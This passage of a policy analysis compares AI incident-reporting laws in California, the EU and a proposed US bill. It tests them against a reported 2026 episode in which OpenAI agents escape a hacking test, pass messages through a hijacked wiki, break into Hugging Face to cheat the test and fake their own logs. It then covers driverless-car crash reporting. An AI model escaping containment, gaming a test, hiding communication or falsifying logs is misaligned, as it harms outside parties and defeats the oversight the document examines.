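The mismatch shows when a model breaks into a company's servers and copies its data. Such an attack injures nobody, and most companies don't count as critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property, and LawAI says that in the context of AI systems the word seems to refer to physical objects. On that reading, the developer would have nothing to report. (SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but then requires a billion dollars' worth of damage.)

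The European Commission has tried to close the gap through guidance. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. The Code of Practice has similar wording. One could still read this as covering only attacks on a model, not attacks by one. LawAI thinks it covers both, because a model that copies out its own weights is the attacker, and because the Code requires a report if a model's involvement led to a breach, even indirectly.

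LawAI's reading fits the purpose of the duty, but it depends on documents that don't bind a court. Only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer that ignores its guidelines takes a risk. If the developer challenged a fine, the judges would start from the Act's list of harms, which doesn't mention cyberattacks. Neither document settles how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

This uncertainty may already have affected reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the European AI Office. LawAI suspects that doubts about the scope of the duty played a part, though the company may have had other reasons. The Act is also clearest about models on the EU market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover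 an incident involving only an internal model. LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that the duty covers attacks by models, and to extend it to near misses that show a material increase in risk.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, goes furthest towards requiring developers to report danger before it does harm. The developer of a designated model would have seven days to report after it knows or reasonably believes that there has been "reportable activity", a term that covers several quite different things.

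The behavioural part of the list would require a developer to report signs that a model is attempting to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. The agent that deleted its logs would plainly qualify, without anyone having to estimate the catastrophic risk first. The bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to bring it out, but only if the model isn't in regular use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act if it were.

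The rules on weights would cover theft attempts with a credible chance of success, as well as a model's attempts to copy itself out. Other clauses would cover what a model can do, even if it has never done it: materially help attack important software or infrastructure, give people the means to make weapons they otherwise couldn't, or speed up AI research unprompted where this could have serious implications for security or safety.

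The bill would also require developers to report near misses, which it defines as serious dangers that were reasonably likely to occur but didn't, for reasons unrelated to the developer's own precautions. For example, a developer would report an attack that the attacker abandoned for lack of skill, but not one that the developer's filter blocked. Excluding cases where safeguards worked keeps the number of reports down, but officials would learn little about which safeguards are close to failing.

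The Secretary of Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office says the 48-hour notice covers evidence that a model can improve itself. The legislative text is narrower, since such evidence would trigger the notice only if the risk were imminent or continuing.

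In return, developers would get legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm, enforce the reporting duty itself, or prove wrongdoing from evidence they had obtained independently. With these protections, a company would have far less to lose by describing a near miss candidly.

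The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists Moran as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

If Congress passed Moran's bill, California might stop receiving some reports directly. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply with that law instead, even if it doesn't require any report to California. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with other federal agencies but doesn't list states among the recipients, so Cal OES would have reason to hesitate before designating it.

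Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with another federal proposal, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft keeps California's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, and its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm. But the definition omits deception of the developer's controls, the only kind of incident that California makes reportable even when no one has been hurt.

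### Harm or warning signs

Legislators are choosing whether the duty to report should start when harm has occurred (a harm trigger) or when there are signs that it might occur (a warning-sign trigger).

Harm is easier to recognise, because an injury has a date and usually a witness, and a company can't easily persuade itself that a death was immaterial. There will also be few reports, so a small office can read them all. But the authority finds out too late to prevent the harm, and it may already know about the worst events. If a model helped to kill more than 50 people, Cal OES would probably know about the deaths before a report arrived 15 days later. The report could still be useful, because officials may know about an outbreak or a blackout without knowing that a model had a part in it. Once they knew, they could ask whether other copies of the model were doing the same thing.

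Warning signs appear while there is still time to act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports Moran's bill, argues that leaders need to identify risks early so they can respond before incidents grow into larger threats. But warning signs vary widely in seriousness. An agent that tries a blocked website twice and one that forges its own logs have both attempted to get around a safeguard. Moran's clause on behaviour sets no threshold of seriousness, so the Commerce Department would have to set one in its guidelines.

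Capabilities are also awkward triggers because they emerge gradually over weeks of testing and then stay, whereas an incident happens on a particular day. If every new frontier model can find weaknesses in important software, developers will have to file a report for each one, and officials will learn little from the reports beyond the fact that a new model exists. Developers' regular risk reports seem a better place for that information, with an incident report only when a model turns out to be much more capable than its developer expected.

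LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 could avoid part of the problem by making certain events reportable even if no harm followed. A developer would have to report when someone accessed unreleased weights without permission, when a model circumvented the developer's controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, and when critical infrastructure was damaged or disrupted. All of these are warning signs of something worse, but a developer can observe them without estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe. This improves on California's rule about deception, which also provides early warning but depends on a judgement that no company can make with confidence. Some judgement would still be needed, since someone must decide whether the agent with the blocked website has circumvented a control.

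The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the State Department show how hard it is to write a list of reportable incidents. SB 53 doesn't cover them, because they injured nobody, did far less than a billion dollars of damage, and nothing suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. Moran's bill might not cover them either, because the model used a public form, which is hard to describe as unauthorised access, and apparently wasn't trying to evade anyone. LawAI's list might cover them, depending on whether restricting the model to a practice copy counts as a control.

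LawAI would add a catch-all for near misses and for any other incident that the developer believes has a material bearing on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that this creates no legal uncertainty because the developer only has to report incidents it already believes are material. This also makes the rule weak against a company that would rather not know, since a regulator would have to prove what its staff believed. With such companies, the regulator would have to rely mainly on LawAI's list of observable events and its proposed duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

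### Too few reports, or too many

California's current rules probably produce too few reports. A model can break out of a test and attack another company's computers without meeting any of the four definitions, and the developer then decides whether to tell anyone. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, said after the escapes of 2026 that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough.

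A narrow definition also makes the results hard to interpret. If the first annual summary shows no critical safety incidents, readers of the aggregated total will not be able to tell whether the models behaved well, developers resolved every doubtful case in their own favour, or the year's serious events fell outside the law.

A reporting rule can also produce too many reports to be useful. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a month and try to get around a restriction in one of every 100,000. If each attempt had to be reported, that company alone would file 100 reports a month, nearly all of them trivial. Officials could easily miss a serious one, and a company could hide a serious event by describing it blandly and filing it with the rest. The usual remedy is to require immediate reports of the most severe events and periodic summaries of the others. SB 53 already has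 both channels. LawAI would add more to the quarterly summaries, including risks from automated AI research and any finding that a model has reached or is likely to reach a dangerous capability. It would also require an update within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level last reported.

State officials have to triage the incident reports they receive. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to do this among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Triage requires people who can tell from a short and plain statement whether a deleted log is a nuisance or an emergency. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that both Cal OES and the attorney general need access to that kind of expertise. Because a report contains only four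 items, even an expert may have to call the developer to find out what happened.

California may soon change the definition. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations, released two months later, include expanded incident reporting and much heavier measures, such as independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). By then, New York and Illinois will have just begun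 to enforce definitions close to the one California is reconsidering.

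## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU's reporting duty for almost a year. The break-in caused no physical injuries, but OpenAI called it unprecedented, so it is a good test of whether reporting duties cover the events that governments most want to know about.

### Who knew what, and when

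The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, so it could measure their full ability. It had kept them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to find them.

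OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. The attack therefore did not raise their scores. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

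According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The dates below come from OpenAI's August account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI, from late May |
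| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The security team, whose leaders did not know about the messages |
| 8 July | OpenAI has restarted its security tests, and agents get back onto the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the attack and stopped it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
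| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and a day later OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |

The California attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, gives a different account of the discovery. It alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference could matter to a regulator because California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

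### What came out later

On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Two days later Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. According to the California Assembly paper, a wrongly configured test environment had let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

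Most of the September revelations came from outsiders. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the spring takeover of a dormant German wiki, which the agents had used to pass messages. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that independent researchers had found more sites where agents took unauthorised actions. The researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI from outside the company, so the link to OpenAI was an allegation. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports a finding that the behaviour bypassed restrictions but did not amount to hacking. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

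*OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties, including one in which agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*). A month earlier, the company had written that the Hugging Face events did not affect customer data, though the images may have come from a different episode. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) adds that agents had read data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI paused training and said its review would take months.

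The largest count so far comes from the attorney general's complaint, which says OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents". Its opening pages don't define a loss of control, so these incidents could range from trivial to grave.

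OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack the day after making the connection but kept quiet about the wiki for several months. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company says it treated the attack as a security incident because it had affected the security of OpenAI and others. It treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued something its developer did not intend, and thought it resembled behaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI now says that its disclosure practices for misalignment need to expand, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour. Without such a standard, how soon outsiders learned of each incident depended on how OpenAI classified it.

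### What the authorities received

Neither Cal OES nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly whether the company filed a report under SB 53. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for one. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include Cal OES.

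The public might not find out anyway, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must also leave out of its annual summary anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the text at Counsel Stack. OpenAI may have described the incident in one of its quarterly summaries of internal risk, but those are confidential too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

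The European Commission has been more forthcoming about some incidents. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters because the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" and the takeover happened in the spring. The Commission also told Euractiv, for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI had not formally reported.

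There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI filed a formal European report on the Hugging Face incident itself. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep information it obtains from companies confidential, so its silence doesn't indicate whether OpenAI filed one. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies by mid-October. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents.

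### The definitions applied

No court has applied any of the reporting definitions to the Hugging Face attack, so the answers here are analysis, not legal findings. The deadlines in the table run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Law or proposal | Would it have required a report? | Deadline | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Arguably | 4 August | Whether agents hid their activity to deceive OpenAI, and how much the incident showed catastrophic risk to have risen |
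| New York RAISE Act | Arguably, had it been in force | 23 July | As for California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Arguably, had it been in force | 23 July | As for California |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | 25 July | What GPT-5.6 Sol did, and whether it was on the EU market at the time |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, had it been law and covered the models | 27 July | Whether the Commerce Department would have designated the unreleased model |

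#### California, New York and Illinois

Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer could require a report. The Assembly's background paper omits this rule and describes the reporting duty as covering only death, injury and damage above $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena examined the rule in July and found every part of it uncertain. They couldn't tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came on 26 August, when METR published its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, their conduct probably meets the deception requirement.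 On 10 August, before METR published its findings, Snow had given his view that the hack fell short of the rule.

The rule exempts deception in a test designed to bring it out. This exemption probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as anyone knows, did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED took the exemption to cover this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better.

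The incident must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest part to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk a little, and an attack that caused limited financial loss and injured nobody is far less severe than mass death. But in its August post, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world and says that agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed. Having written this, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a regulator that the risk had not materially increased. It still had a respectable argument for not reporting in early August, and that may have been enough, since SB 53 leaves the first judgement to the developer.

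The laws in New York and Illinois would have raised the same doubts, with less time to resolve them.

#### The European Union

In the *Lawfare* article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Maarten Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to apply, since agents gained high-level access to Hugging Face's production systems. That rule may cover only attacks on a developer's own models and infrastructure, but OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. This gives the AI Office a second argument that the incident was reportable, especially if the cluster held model weights or could have led the agents to them.

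OpenAI's better objection would be that the unreleased model falls outside the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model that drove the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was on the EU market by early July, the attack involved a model that the Act clearly covers. The same attack by unreleased models alone might not be reportable.

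#### The proposed federal Act

Representative Moran's bill would give the clearest answer, because it lists both things the agents tried to do: gain unauthorised access to systems and get around safeguards. Its exemption for behaviour that a test was designed to bring out would make little difference, for the reason Arnold and Llerena give about SB 53. This assumes that the Commerce Department had known about the research model and designated it.

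The bill is also the only one of these measures that could have produced a useful warning. Every deadline in the table falls after 21 July, when the attack was already public. But the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would run from when a developer knew or reasonably believed that reportable activity had occurred, and a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. If that team's knowledge counted as the company's, and the bill covered the model, a report would have been due in early June, about five weeks before the break-in. Someone on the team would still have had to recognise that the activity was reportable and tell whoever files reports. OpenAI's account suggests that the information did not reach the people handling the July outage.

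#### Anthropic's cases and the leaked images

Anthropic's three incidents make a weaker case under SB 53, because nobody has publicly alleged that the Claude models deceived the company, and they reached the internet through a configuration error. The incidents would probably count as unauthorised access under Moran's bill, unless the exemption applied because the models reasonably treated the outside systems as part of the test. Under the EU Code, whether they had to be reported would depend on how serious each breach was and which models were on the market.

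The 53 images fall outside the state definitions of a critical safety incident because nobody was hurt. In Europe they could count as a serious incident if posting them broke rules that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy. That depends partly on whether the images show identifiable people, which OpenAI declined to say.

### The argument over voluntary disclosure

Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack shows the state laws require reports too late. Officials often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or how much the risk has grown, but the laws require a report only if both are already established. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capability, and failures of safety or security, even if no harm followed. In urgent cases, a company could send a simple notice and supply the details after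 dealing with the problem.

They also listed what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face incident, including how hard it was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether the company had seen anything similar. OpenAI answered much of this five weeks later, in far more detail than SB 53 would have required. But it limited the outside inquiry. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 1047, told Mission Local that this left open what OpenAI knew and when.

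Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible but not certain, because SB 1047 made a model acting on its own initiative reportable only where this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have raised much the same argument as under SB 53. Calvin says the vetoed bill would also have required audits and measures to prevent companies from losing control of their models. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In Congress, two House members responded with a bill that would combine incident reporting with a power to shut models down (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

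Voluntary disclosure arguably worked. OpenAI announced its role within about a day of discovering it, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration and said that AI safety would be solved "in the open". Anthropic then searched its own records and published what it found, although no law clearly required either step. Arnold and Llerena, who want stricter duties, agree that public discussion by outside experts was invaluable. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have allowed such discussion.

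But Hugging Face had already announced the breach when OpenAI came forward, and Hugging Face's investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. The wiki incident is a better test of what a company does when no victim has spoken up, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about it until Reuters reported on it. Anthropic, by contrast, found and published its three cases itself. KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers did not mean they had none. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that don't, as Arnold and Llerena warn, and within four months of its disclosure OpenAI was defending a lawsuit from the state of California.

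## Crash reports for driverless vehicles

On 29 June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, ordered companies that run driverless cars in the United States to report crashes. It served this Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order is the closest counterpart on the roads to an incident-reporting duty for AI. These companies have much less choice about disclosure than OpenAI, which could decide for itself whether to announce its agents' takeover of a German wiki.

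### Who reports, and which crashes count

NHTSA requires these reports under existing federal law, which lets it demand reports from anyone so that it can find defective vehicles and have manufacturers recall them. It names the companies that must report, and each company's duty begins when it receives the order. In 2026 the list had 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators, start-ups and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia. People who only own or drive the cars do not have to report.

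The order covers two kinds of technology. A *Level 2* system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human driver within the area and conditions they are designed for.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. They cover a crash if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Without this window, a company could blame the driver if its system handed back control just before the impact. The company must report a crash even if its vehicle touched nothing, for example if the vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post.

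The deadline runs from when the company gets "notice" of a crash, which the order defines broadly. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts, even if the company hasn't verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June.

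| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten | Five days, if a vehicle hit them |
| An airbag goes off | Five days | Five days |
| A truck tows a vehicle away | Five days | Five days, for automated driving systems only |
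| Lesser crash of an automated driving system | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, for property damage above $1,000, or for any damage if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
| No new crashes or updates that month | A report confirming this | No report |

Companies no longer have to tell NHTSA when another vehicle bumps a robotaxi waiting at a red light and leaves a $500 dent. The amendment also lets one company report on behalf of all those responsible for the same vehicle. After the first report of a serious crash, a company must send an update by the middle of the next month if it learns something materially new about certain items, such as the worst injury.

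NHTSA said the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. That is a fair argument for allowing five days, although a deadline matters most for companies that would not have contacted the agency themselves. NHTSA now estimates that all the reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs the companies about $2.4 million in labour. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport crashes.

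The order remains in force in late 2026 and is set to expire in April 2028. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on continuing to collect the data. It received 14, most of them supportive, and decided to keep the rules unchanged. In May it requested approval to collect the data for three more years, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

### What the published reports can tell

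NHTSA publishes nearly everything on the form. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. These are much of what an outsider would want to know. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly all the written accounts, some of which were blacked out entirely. Federal records of fatal crashes are also redacted, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from them.

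Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. General Motors, for example, owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and both had filed a report on each Cruise crash. Removing the repeats left 977 incidents. About a quarter of these had happened off public roads or under manual driving, or were not really crashes, as when a parking gate came down on a car. The researchers excluded these and two others with too little detail, which left 736.

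They then read each account and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of the crashes to the police. The raw total would therefore overstate the number of serious crashes by a factor of more than ten. The 2025 amendment should reduce the number of reports about minor crashes, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't show that the cars became safer.

A clean count still can't show which company is safer, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Suppose company A reports 120 crashes in a year and company B reports 30. A's cars drove 40 million miles and B's drove 5 million:

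A: 120 ÷ 40 = 3 crashes per million miles

B: 30 ÷ 5 = 6 crashes per million miles

Company A filed four times as many crash reports as the other company but has half the crash rate, so a reader who had only the reports would probably conclude that A is more dangerous.

The real data has the same gap. Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles and 50 involved Cruise's, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise. Waymo's cars had 64 of their crashes while driving with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

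The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers did on city streets. It did not cover freeways, where Waymo was not yet running driverless cars. Waymo's lower injury rate is partly due to empty cars, since 31 of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside.

Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet closely and will usually know about a scraped bumper within minutes. A carmaker may receive little or no data from a Level 2 car it has sold, and might hear about a crash only when the customer complains or sues. If company B in the example detected only half of its crashes, its true rate would be 12 per million miles, and its poor equipment would have made it look safer. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse.

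Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and place, that the form use standard codes for damage and injuries, and that NHTSA forbid companies from completely redacting a written account. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo supports fuller reporting, which makes sense because its mileage figures make it look good.

Despite these faults, the order achieves NHTSA's main aim of drawing attention to crashes worth investigating. Earlier rules required only quarterly reports of certain deaths and injuries, and only after someone had alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify which vehicles had automated driving, so investigators could not have used them to spot a pattern in one company's software.

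### Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The version of the order then in force, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), required a report within a day and an update within ten days. Cruise filed both without mentioning the dragging. The reports described a pedestrian struck after another driver had hit her, which made the crash sound like bad luck. The dragging suggested a defect, because the car had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it.

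Cruise also met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. The DMV said that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback, and that Cruise staff who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. The DMV obtained the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

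In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, fined Cruise $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept at least two years of closer supervision. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

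The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the unit in late 2024, according to Police1. Cruise was already losing a lot of money, so the false report was probably not the only reason.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, although the order required reports within one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, so a company that had not received any information might not have been late. But excusing companies that don't know about crashes gives them little reason to keep their data collection working.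 It is unclear whether the inquiry has led to a penalty.

### California's permits and the Waymo restriction

Companies must report crashes under NHTSA's order, but they don't need the agency's permission to operate. California requires permission, and a manufacturer must test its vehicles there with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Under rules approved in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Charging passengers for rides also requires authorisation from the Public Utilities Commission.

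The 2026 rules also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless vehicles must leave or stay out of, Sierra Daily News reports. This power is the closest thing in AI law to the Red Flag Act's rule that a traction engine had to stop when someone raised a hand, though only officials can use it.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and the video spread on social media. The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing but still allows the cars on city streets,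 according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the events near the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Both statements can be true, since the DMV was worried about what would happen if the cars kept driving this way. Waymo cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the DMV's spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

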